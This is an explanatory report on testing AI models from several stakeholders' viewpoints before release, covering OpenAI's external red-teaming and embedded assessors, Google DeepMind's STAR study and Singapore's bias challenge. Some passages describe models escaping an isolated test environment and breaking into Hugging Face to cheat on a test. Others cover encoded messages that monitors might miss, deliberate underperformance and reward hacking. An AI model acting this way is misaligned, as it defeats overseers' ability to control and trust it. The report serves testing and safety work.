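# Testing AI models from several stakeholders' viewpoints before release

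## What testing from several viewpoints means

Testing an AI model from several stakeholders' viewpoints means having people who relate to its possible harms in different ways try it before release. Some testers act as attackers. Others are domain experts, defenders, ordinary users, members of a group that a harm would affect, or public authorities. The developer can use their findings to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which limits. Developers mix testers because people look for the failures they know about, and no one knows about all of them.

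### One image editor, six testers

In September 2026, OpenAI released a new image editor for ChatGPT. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reports that it keeps people and pets looking like themselves much better than its predecessor did. Most customers want this, but so do forgers. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, its release report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI acknowledges that without safeguards the added realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual images of real people.

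An attacker would look for a way around the filters that produces a sexual image of a real person. A domain expert, such as a bank's document examiner, would judge whether an identity card forged with the editor would be accepted at a bank counter. A defender, such as a newsroom fact-checker, has to catch fakes once they circulate, and so would test whether the marks showing an image's origin survive cropping and screenshots. OpenAI adds two such marks: C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

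An ordinary user has the opposite worry, that the editor will refuse to remove a stranger from a beach photo. OpenAI (2025) measured this kind of over-refusal, alongside unsafe output, in an earlier image generator. It drew the test from thousands of conversations that outside testers had held with the system.

People whom the images could target notice different harms. A picture that removes a woman's headscarf contains no nudity, so a filter for sexual content may let it through, but in her family it could do as much damage as a nude. Public authorities care most about illegal images, above all sexual images of children. Testing for these was long legally risky in Britain because a tester who produced one by accident could commit an offence, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explained. The UK government's *Crime and Policing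 Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the statute that changed this, describes ministers' power to permit chosen organisations to hold abuse-image generators for testing.

OpenAI tested the editor with an automated set of prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies, and published the results. A forbidden image reached the user's screen for 1.09% of the prompts with one of the feature's two models and 1.41% with the other. The previous editor's rate was 1.64%, and OpenAI found neither difference from it statistically significant. Researchers call such a figure an attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that judges, here automated ones, score as having produced a harmful result. It covers the attacker's viewpoint for a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI had already thought of. It reflects harms like the headscarf picture only if somebody thought to put such a picture in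 the test set and label it as harmful.

### Names and definitions

The phrase "multi-perspective capability testing" describes this practice, but it is not an established method and has no standard protocol. People in the field use narrower terms. External red-teaming uses outside testers picked by the developer, while public red-teaming is open to anyone and often takes place at an event. Participatory red-teaming recruits members of the groups that a harm would affect. Sociotechnical red-teaming examines the people and institutions around a model as well as its output. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and uplift studies measure what it can help people do. Both are included here when the testers bring more than one viewpoint.

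Some viewpoints appear in testing far more often than others. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who do red teaming, notes that the perspectives of affected communities are often absent or tokenised. One response is to simulate the missing people. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model writes attacks in the character of a persona, which human testers can draft themselves. This costs little and spares people some exposure to harmful material. But the model can draw only on what it has learned about such a person, which seems a poor guide to failures that nobody has written down.

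Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses. AI testers borrowed the word from cybersecurity, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In standard red-teaming, the developer's own staff, contractors or automated tools test the system against harm categories that the developer has chosen. OpenAI's automated test of the image editor is an example.

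A capability test measures what a model can do, or can help a person do, whether or not it would normally refuse. A safeguard is anything that limits harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters, account checks or restricted access. The image editor has several safeguards that run in sequence. One check screens the request before generation starts, another screens any text and pictures that reach the image generator, and the last screens the finished image before the user sees it.

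A threat model describes who might do what harm, to whom and by what steps. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the standards agency NIST, uses the term "threat profile", which should cover the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how that use would lead to harm. For the image editor, one threat model describes a student who takes a classmate's photo from social media, turns it into a sexual image and sends it around the school.

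Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

If 10 of 100 novices finish a task with a search engine and 30 of 100 finish it with the model, U is 3. If nobody can finish it unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which the researchers treat as a flag that the model has given people a new ability. They also ask for a third group, the model working alone, because a person who merely passes on the model's complete answer has contributed nothing. They criticize red-teaming because it usually stops once a harmful output appears, without checking whether anyone could use it.

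Reports of the ratio should include the raw numbers. U is 5 whether successes rise from 1 to 5 per 1,000 people or from 100 to 500, but the second rise adds 100 times as many successful people.

### Three questions that tests can confuse

What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold are separate matters, and a result on one reveals little about the others. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed one kind of evaluation for dangerous capabilities and another for a model's propensity to apply them harmfully. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise treats measuring capabilities and red-teaming safeguards as distinct practices, and suggests testing a model both with and without its safeguards.

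The most common mistake is to read a refusal as an inability. A model that declines every question about pathogens will score badly on a biology test even if it can answer correctly. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore advises testers to check whether a low score reflects limited ability, refusal, or deliberate underperformance.

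A model can also have a dangerous capability without a tendency to misuse it on its own. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno points out that a model may obediently help a malicious user, which makes it dangerous without being misaligned (departing from what its developers and users intended). In other cases, a model has the capability and uses it in a way nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had found a way out of their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

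Domain experts can judge a model's capabilities, and attackers are well suited to test its safeguards. Ordinary users, who are not trying to make the model do anything in particular, often reveal its tendencies.

### Who should test what

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines recommend choosing a red team for its ability to succeed at the task, and list domain expertise, independence from the developer, diversity of perspectives and freedom from conflicting incentives as factors to consider. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* gives science, cybersecurity, regional political knowledge and languages spoken as examples of what testers can bring. In this report, a matched tester is a tester or rater who belongs to the group that the harm under test would affect. The matches below are judgements about which people can notice which problems.

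| Capability area | Viewpoints best placed to test it | What they can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Domain experts; novices in the attacker's role; public authorities | Experts: whether instructions would work in a laboratory. Novices: whether the model gets a beginner past a hard step. Authorities: which plots and actors are realistic |
| Hacking | Skilled attackers; defenders | Attackers: whether the model can carry an intrusion through. Defenders: whether the same skill finds and repairs flaws first |
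| Fraud and persuasion | Fraud investigators; ordinary users | Investigators: what real swindlers lack. Users: whether the message takes them in |
| Sexual and deceptive images | Attackers; affected people; public authorities | Attackers: whether filters hold. Affected people: which images wound. Authorities: which images break the law |
| Advice to vulnerable users | Clinicians; ordinary users, including people who have lived through a crisis | Clinicians: whether a reply is safe. Users: how people in distress really write, and how a reply lands |
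| Discrimination | Matched testers; experts in law and language | Matched testers: slurs and stereotypes that outsiders miss. Experts: whether unequal treatment is unlawful |
| Privacy | Attackers; affected people; data-protection authorities | Attackers: whether the model gives up personal data. Affected people: which details expose them. Authorities: whether the disclosure is lawful |

The case for matched testers is easiest to make for discrimination, because the people a stereotype targets have experienced it in forms that an engineer has not. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) treats this experience as a form of expertise and examines the psychological harm to participants of using it this way.

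### Which capabilities deserve a test

A general-purpose model can do far more things than anyone has time to test, so testers need a rule for choosing. A good one is to test a capability if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", which is how Musheno, writing for CSIS, defines a dangerous capability. He reserves "significantly dangerous" for changes that let more people reach the harmful outcome, or that make it substantially faster, larger in scale, more reliable or easier to conceal.

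He explains the idea with ladders and gates. A gate is the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents difficulty, not the severity of the harm. A ladder is the actor's resources, which include money, expertise, materials, access and an audience. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones. A model can explain uranium enrichment, but an ordinary person still has no centrifuges or uranium, so the gate stays out of reach. A state with a civilian nuclear programme already has most of the ladder, so the same explanation may matter more to it.

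For example, the student with the classmate's photo also has a motive and an audience, and until recently lacked only the skill to make a convincing fake. An image editor without safeguards supplies that skill. A test that ranked capabilities by how impressive they look would put image editing far below weapons design, even though it gives this student the last thing needed to cause harm.

For each capability, a tester has to establish the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model eases, and by how much. CSIS also asks which human steps and physical barriers remain, and whether the same capability would help defenders.

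The field began with the model's capabilities. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes listed nine dangerous ones, including hacking, deception, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation. They were concerned with extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. The ladder instead starts from a person with a purpose, so it also includes smaller harms with low gates.

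The rule has two weaknesses. First, it relies on someone identifying the right obstacle in advance. The Frontier Model Forum calls tests of this kind bottleneck assessments. It also describes threat simulations, in which novices attempt a safe version of a large part of a harmful process, with and without the model. A simulation costs more, but it can reveal that the model helps with a step no expert had marked as hard. Second, the rule is hard to apply where nobody intends harm. A person in crisis who confides in a chatbot is not trying to get past an obstacle, but the chatbot may still remove one by taking the place of a friend or doctor who would have noticed the crisis. Clinicians and users are more likely to list that obstacle than people who focus on attackers.

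### From a finding to less harm

Testing limits harm only if the testers find the problem, the developer acts on it, the safeguard works after release, and the harm decreases instead of moving to another tool.

Whether testing finds a problem depends on who does it and what resources they have. A red team with a week and no specialist knowledge may report nothing where a patient attacker would succeed. This is why the U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to compare the team's expertise, time and resources with those of the actor it imitates.

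A finding doesn't automatically lead to action. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, makes acting on findings the last of four steps, after assembling the team, running the attacks and analysing the outputs. Majumdar and colleagues write that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless it is followed by tracking each issue, ranking it by risk, fixing it, and verifying that the fix causes no new problems.

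After release, far more people use a model than tested it, and some will keep trying to get around its safeguards. In 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute described safeguards as often brittle, because models that refuse a harmful request will often comply when someone rephrases it. Users can remove many safeguards outright from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

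Even a safeguard that holds may only send people to other models. Offenders already adapt off-the-shelf models to produce child abuse images, according to the UK government. A perfect filter in ChatGPT would not affect those models. A student who acts on impulse may give up when the nearest app refuses, but a determined offender will not. No pre-release test can measure how many people give up, because that depends on downstream use, meaning what people do with a model after release. An account of a case therefore has to go beyond the system card and cover who tested the model, what they found, what the developer changed, whether the change held, and what happened to the harm.

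## How OpenAI uses outside experts before a release

OpenAI has invited outsiders to attack its major models before release since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how a developer runs such a campaign. OpenAI staff wrote it, so it is better evidence of how the company organises the testing than of how well the testing works.

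OpenAI wants outside experts to discover new risks, find ways around safeguards, supply specialist knowledge, and assess its models without the company's conflicts of interest. It can cite flaws that outsiders found and it then fixed. Their independence is harder to demonstrate, because OpenAI chooses the testers, sets their scope and has a say in what they publish.

### Planning a campaign

OpenAI's staff usually make the first decisions about which areas to test. They consider early results, which show where the new model is likely to outdo the last one, as well as past trouble with content policies and the ways people are likely to use the product. Ideally they also attach a hypothesis to each area, in the form of a small threat model that answers "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

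In the natural sciences, for example, testers ask whether the model changes the speed, cost or expertise that risky work requires. In medicine, they look for overconfident answers and invented citations. In hiring and lending, they look for bias by race, religion or political affiliation. After joining, outside testers can refine these questions or add areas that OpenAI's staff missed.

The areas to be tested largely determine whom OpenAI invites. For GPT-4, its 2023 language model, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it needed people who understood misleading images and biased depictions. Ahmad and colleagues add that the best mix of testers may vary by age, gender, education, location and language. OpenAI can select testers by these traits, but it decides for each campaign whether such testers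 are needed.

OpenAI then chooses which version of the model to show the testers and writes instructions that describe the model, its existing safeguards and how to report results. When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often lets testers explore freely. More structured campaigns set the domain, the threat model and the format of the findings in advance.

The interface also affects what testers can do. Through the API, the interface programmers use, they can send large batches of requests automatically. The consumer product gives them a better idea of what customers will experience. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that can display several answers to the same request side by side, which helps testers see whether a behavior recurs.

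Testers usually record each finding in a set format. They save the request and the output, or the whole conversation, then name the type of harm, rate its severity and explain the rating. The explanation is useful because the tester often knows something OpenAI's staff do not. For example, someone who follows a region's politics may see a threat in a sentence that looks harmless to an engineer at OpenAI.

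### Which version the testers see

A model changes a lot in the months before launch. Developers use post-training, the later stage of training, to turn a raw model into a usable assistant and teach it to refuse some requests. They then add filters and other protections around it. Testers can come in at any point in this process, but each point has a drawback.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
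|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, before release | What the model can do, early enough to influence its later training | The model may be hard to use and may not show its full ability |
| Partial safeguards, before release | Whether trained refusals hold, and which abilities post-training has added | The filters around the model may be missing |
| Full safeguards, before release | Whether refusals and at least some of the filters hold together | Monitoring and action against abusive accounts may be missing |
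| After release | How the whole product behaves, including enforcement and connected tools | The public already has the model |

If outside experts test a model early, OpenAI has time to retrain it, but their findings may be obsolete by launch because the model has since gained abilities or safeguards. Findings from the finished product are accurate, but by then OpenAI may only have time to add a new filter.

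Even a model without safeguards can be a poor choice for measuring danger if it has had no post-training, because it may answer so clumsily that a chemist concludes it knows little chemistry. A "helpful-only" model avoids this problem because its developer has trained it to answer every request, even a harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, as part of the assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts tried their own scenarios on such a model, so refusals could not hide what it knew.

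Outside evaluators have not always tested OpenAI's models before release. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o in 2024, after OpenAI had released its text version. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and the final launch candidates.

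For GPT-5, groups working on hacking and biosafety tested the model with and without its safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which let them look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. Most of this work consists of capability tests that outside groups run with their own methods. OpenAI doesn't call it red-teaming, a term it reserves for attacks on particular safeguards.

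### From findings to automated tests

After a campaign, OpenAI's staff compare the findings with company policy. Some outputs plainly break a rule, but where no rule applies, the staff decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI turned a few human discoveries into a large test. Testers who were free to explore found gaps in how the system handled misleading images, sexual images and images of self-harm. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to generate many more requests based on the testers' requests in some of these areas. In DALL-E 3, a language model reads the user's request and writes the instructions for the image generator. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether this language model either refused each forbidden request or rewrote it enough to comply with policy.

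OpenAI can easily rerun a test like this whenever it changes a system. But GPT-4 both wrote the new requests and graded the responses, so a harm it failed to recognise could be left out of the requests and missed in the grading. Like the image editor's automated test, this one is good at catching old failures that return, but OpenAI still needs people to find new ones.

Testers of GPT-4 discovered that it could encrypt and decrypt text, an ability that is not harmful in itself. In response, OpenAI studied whether the model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover the original. If models could reliably exchange messages this way, a person monitoring them might not be able to read the messages. GPT-4 is long outdated, but the example shows why it helps to let experts follow their curiosity, since a test limited to forbidden outputs would probably have missed this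 ability.

### What OpenAI changed

Outside testers found a category of requests that got past DALL-E's defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system. This is the clearest case in the company's account of a finding that led to a fix before release. Ahmad and colleagues give no attack success rate from before or after the change, so readers cannot tell how much stronger the defences became.

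The testers of GPT-4o's voice mode found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. A scammer could use this ability to impersonate people, and an ordinary user would expect the assistant to keep its own voice. OpenAI used the testers' data to develop safeguards and automated tests that detect when the output departs from the preset voice.

Because the testers had many different voices and accents, OpenAI could also use the same data to build tests of the model's abilities and refusals across a range of speakers. Testers who all sounded alike could have found the imitation problem, but their recordings would have been little help in checking whether the assistant worked equally well for everyone.

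OpenAI documented its response to outsiders' advice more fully for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models. To test whether a malicious user could retrain such a model until it became highly capable in biology or hacking, OpenAI tried to do so itself. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results, since few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment to repeat the experiment. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their advice. It published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others, so readers can judge how seriously it took the advice.

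In each case, outside advice changed a safeguard or a test. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts describes the company cancelling or postponing a release because of an outsider's findings.

### The limits OpenAI admits

A campaign tests a model at one point in time, and OpenAI often updates its products afterwards, so the findings go out of date. Campaigns are also too expensive for some smaller developers. They can harm testers, who have to think like attackers and look at disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

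Anyone who learns of a successful attack can use it, so the developer has to control who sees the details. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the developer's fix works. Testers who do their own research or run businesses may gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early. As models become more capable, fewer people know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous.

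OpenAI also writes that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and a way to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Testers can report that two of every hundred forbidden requests succeed, but someone must still decide whether that is too many. If the company sets the threshold itself, it can release the model whatever the testers find.

### Access during training

In 2026 the debate turned to how much access outsiders should have inside the company, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the break-in. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

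Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before launch. The announcement was vaguer than Altman's promise. OpenAI was talking to METR, Redwood Research and others, but it named no partner and set no date or terms of access. Evaluators might do the most sensitive work in its offices.

Access during training would let evaluators examine the causes of a model's behavior as well as the behavior itself. A tester who receives a finished model can catch it deceiving a user, but may not be able to tell whether its training rewarded deception. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI wants assessors to investigate this question. Assessors would also review the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing a given risk adequately, and check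 whether its teams kept to the conditions in them. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published, and could request redactions.

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said its investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

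Part of the dispute concerns METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) confirms that he had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators in that investigation. Balesni was working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

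The two accounts don't fully contradict each other, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something that company policy forbids. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without seeing the messages and the policy. Either way, the firings may affect testing. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who don't know which conversation could get them fired will probably say less.

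### The first embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted.

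METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the computations inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

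All four groups are examining how models behave in training and inside the company. They have deeper access than earlier testers had, but they represent only the viewpoint of technical specialists. Ordinary users and people who could be harmed have no comparable role in this first phase.

Critics object mainly to the restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it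 expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### How independent are the testers?

OpenAI calls this kind of work "third party" assessment. Longpre and Appel define the term more strictly in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, where a developer's own testing is first-party, testing under contract is second-party, and only testing with no contractual relationship is third-party. By that standard, the assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI are second-party. Fully independent researchers generally can't test a model before release unless its developer gives them access. In practice, what matters is how much control the developer keeps after granting that access.

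Transluce discloses in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic. Evaluators also face suspicion about influence from groups other than developers. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have been attacked over close ties to the effective altruism movement.

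Money is another source of influence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the results, but a group that wants another contract still has a reason to be agreeable. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. By contrast, Constantin reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm whose staff will evaluate it, at least $1 billion over five years, though Anthropic argues that the money should come from pooled or government funds.

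OpenAI also sets the limits of each assessment. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within the training run and access it has agreed on with OpenAI. Transluce can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

OpenAI had especially broad control over publication under the contract excerpts it released in 2025. One required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and treated the assessors' own results as confidential information. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Similarly, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

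The 2026 agreements give assessors more freedom to publish. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that refusal.

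These restrictions do little to make a report of a flaw less credible. OpenAI could confirm for itself that requests were getting past DALL-E's filters, whoever had chosen the testers. A favourable report is much harder to interpret. The assessors may have looked thoroughly and found nothing, they may not have had access to the right material, or OpenAI may have removed the evidence. The assessors' right to disclose refused requests and redactions helps readers tell which of these happened.

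Transluce's testing helps the public least with models that OpenAI uses only internally, because its agreement doesn't let it publish any results about them. Transluce will still send its complete findings, including any serious problems in these models, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

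## Testers from the groups at risk in Google and Singapore studies

The assessors inside OpenAI are technical specialists. People whom a model might insult or stereotype have different knowledge, which a developer could use in two ways. These people could attack the model, since they may know where it is likely to fail, or judge what it wrote for other people, since they may recognise insults that outsiders overlook. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the two skills separately and found that these people had an advantage only in judging.

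### How STAR worked

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) describe a January 2024 red-teaming exercise on an unnamed proprietary model. They recruited 313 people living in the United States. Of these, 225 attacked the model and 286 rated the results, so most did both, though nobody handled the same conversation twice. The attackers produced 8,360 dialogues averaging about 16 turns each. The work took 3,236 paid hours, half of them spent on rating.

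When testers can attack whatever they like, many end up testing the same thing. In STAR, software wrote each attacker's instructions by filling in a template with random values. These could include the rule to break, how hard to push, and the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. Attackers also had to commit to a topic before starting. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions specified a target group defined by race, gender or both.

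Random instructions also let the researchers compare groups afterwards without collecting more data. They found that race and gender together predicted the model's failures better than the two taken separately. In exploratory tests, the model was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men. A test that looked at race and gender one at a time could have missed this.

Two people rated each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their rating. Medical professionals judged the dialogues about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When an attacker had targeted a demographic group, the raters normally belonged to that group. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person with the same kind of expertise read the dialogue and both explanations before giving a rating. The researchers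 kept all three ratings.

A majority vote would have hidden the reasons for these disagreements. The written explanations showed that some raters read the rule differently, for example on whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it. Others disagreed about whether to blame the model when the attacker had tricked it. Overall agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that automated judges also reach different verdicts on the same response, so replacing people with software doesn't settle such disputes.

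### Matched raters and matched attackers

To find out whether matching testers to the targeted group made a difference, Weidinger and colleagues gave some dialogues to raters from outside that group. They also assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders.

| Task | Matched testers | Outsiders | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: hate-speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | Yes |
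| Rating: stereotype rule broken | 44% | 41% | No |
| Attacking: targeted rule broken | 26% | 29% | No |
| Attacking: any rule broken | 41% | 35% | No |

If the dialogues were otherwise comparable, a developer that relied on outsiders would count almost a fifth fewer hate-speech violations (9 ÷ 50 = 18%). Chance could easily explain the three-point gap for stereotypes. The paper also reports a combined rate for the two rules, but it gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, so the separate figures are more reliable.

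The explanations suggest that matched raters objected more often when the model alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype about it. Outsiders seemed more willing to excuse a dialogue because the model had refused at some point or added a disclaimer. But outsiders more often faulted the model for leaving a user's offensive remark unchallenged, so the matched raters were not just easier to offend.

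These results don't prove that the matched raters were right, because there is no independent measure of whether a sentence is hateful. Weidinger and colleagues make the moral argument that the people a remark targets have a more legitimate claim to judge it. Their statistics support only the narrower point that the choice of raters changes the result. The study also matched raters using only four racial labels, so a Korean American and an Indian American both counted as matched for an attack on Asians. Finer matching might have produced a larger difference.

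Attackers who belonged to the group they targeted had no clear advantage. Perhaps outsiders know the most common slurs and stereotypes well enough to use them just as effectively. The instructions may also have reduced any advantage by telling everyone which group to attack and which rule to break. The researchers acknowledge that specialists can find such instructions restrictive. Someone with inside knowledge might do better when free to follow a hunch.

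The researchers had the most trouble recruiting from the groups for which matching would have been most informative, and found fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than they wanted. They tested only in English and for selected harms, so the results provide little evidence about groups defined by religion, disability or caste.

### What testers cover and what users report

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of red-teaming with the problems that users report. They gathered dialogues from STAR, from a red-teaming project that Anthropic published in 2022, and from a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023. They added real conversations from 2023 that users had flagged for a model's bad behavior. Software sorted the dialogues into 20 clusters of similar text, and reviewers labeled each cluster. The percentages below are calculated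 from the paper's counts and cover four of the clusters.

| Topic | Anthropic's testers | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |

Advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 conversations that users flagged (30%), but only 20 of the 3,767 dialogues from Anthropic's project (0.5%). STAR's dialogues matched the users' complaints hardly any better. Its instructions steered testers towards race and gender, and a quarter of its dialogues were in that cluster. Generated instructions spread testers evenly over the risks that the designers list, but don't direct them to any others.

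Someone who gets a model to help with a crime has little reason to flag the conversation, so successful misuse will rarely appear among user complaints, however common it is. Flags are better evidence of failures that bother the user than of harm the user intends for somebody else. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's testers looked for the wrong problems. It is also limited because the dialogues came from different models and some real users can upload files, which STAR's testers couldn't do.

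### How Singapore's testers chose the harms

The researchers decided which rules and groups to test in STAR, but testers also had a say in the Singapore study. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised this challenge in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that runs public tests of AI. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies took part in person, from nine Asian countries.

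Participants in the Singapore study tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia by the national programme AI Singapore. Each country's team tested three of the four under code names, so that a developer's reputation wouldn't influence them.

In online workshops before the event, the experts discussed how bias appears in their countries. The organisers used BBQ, an American benchmark for bias, to start the discussion, and the experts from each country then voted on their main concerns. Experts from five of the nine countries put prejudice between regions of their own country in their top three, a category that BBQ lacks. India's experts added caste. Vietnam's were concerned about age bias that favours older people over younger ones, the reverse of what Western tests usually look for.

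The final challenge had categories for gender, geography and national identity, race and religion, and social class, plus an open category for biases particular to one country. No country had put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, so neither got a category. This is a weakness of relying on national experts. A linguist from Jakarta knows Indonesian culture well but may never have experienced the prejudice being tested, and so belongs to the group at risk for only some of the harms.

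The organisers told participants to behave like ordinary users instead of attackers. Some of the problems participants found would have been hard to recognise without local knowledge. In a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, a model gave the illegal gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester recognised ethnic stereotypes that a foreigner might have missed. In another case, a model accepted a false and insulting explanation that a Thai idiom described a stubborn old woman. Thai speakers often use the phrase for someone clever or experienced.

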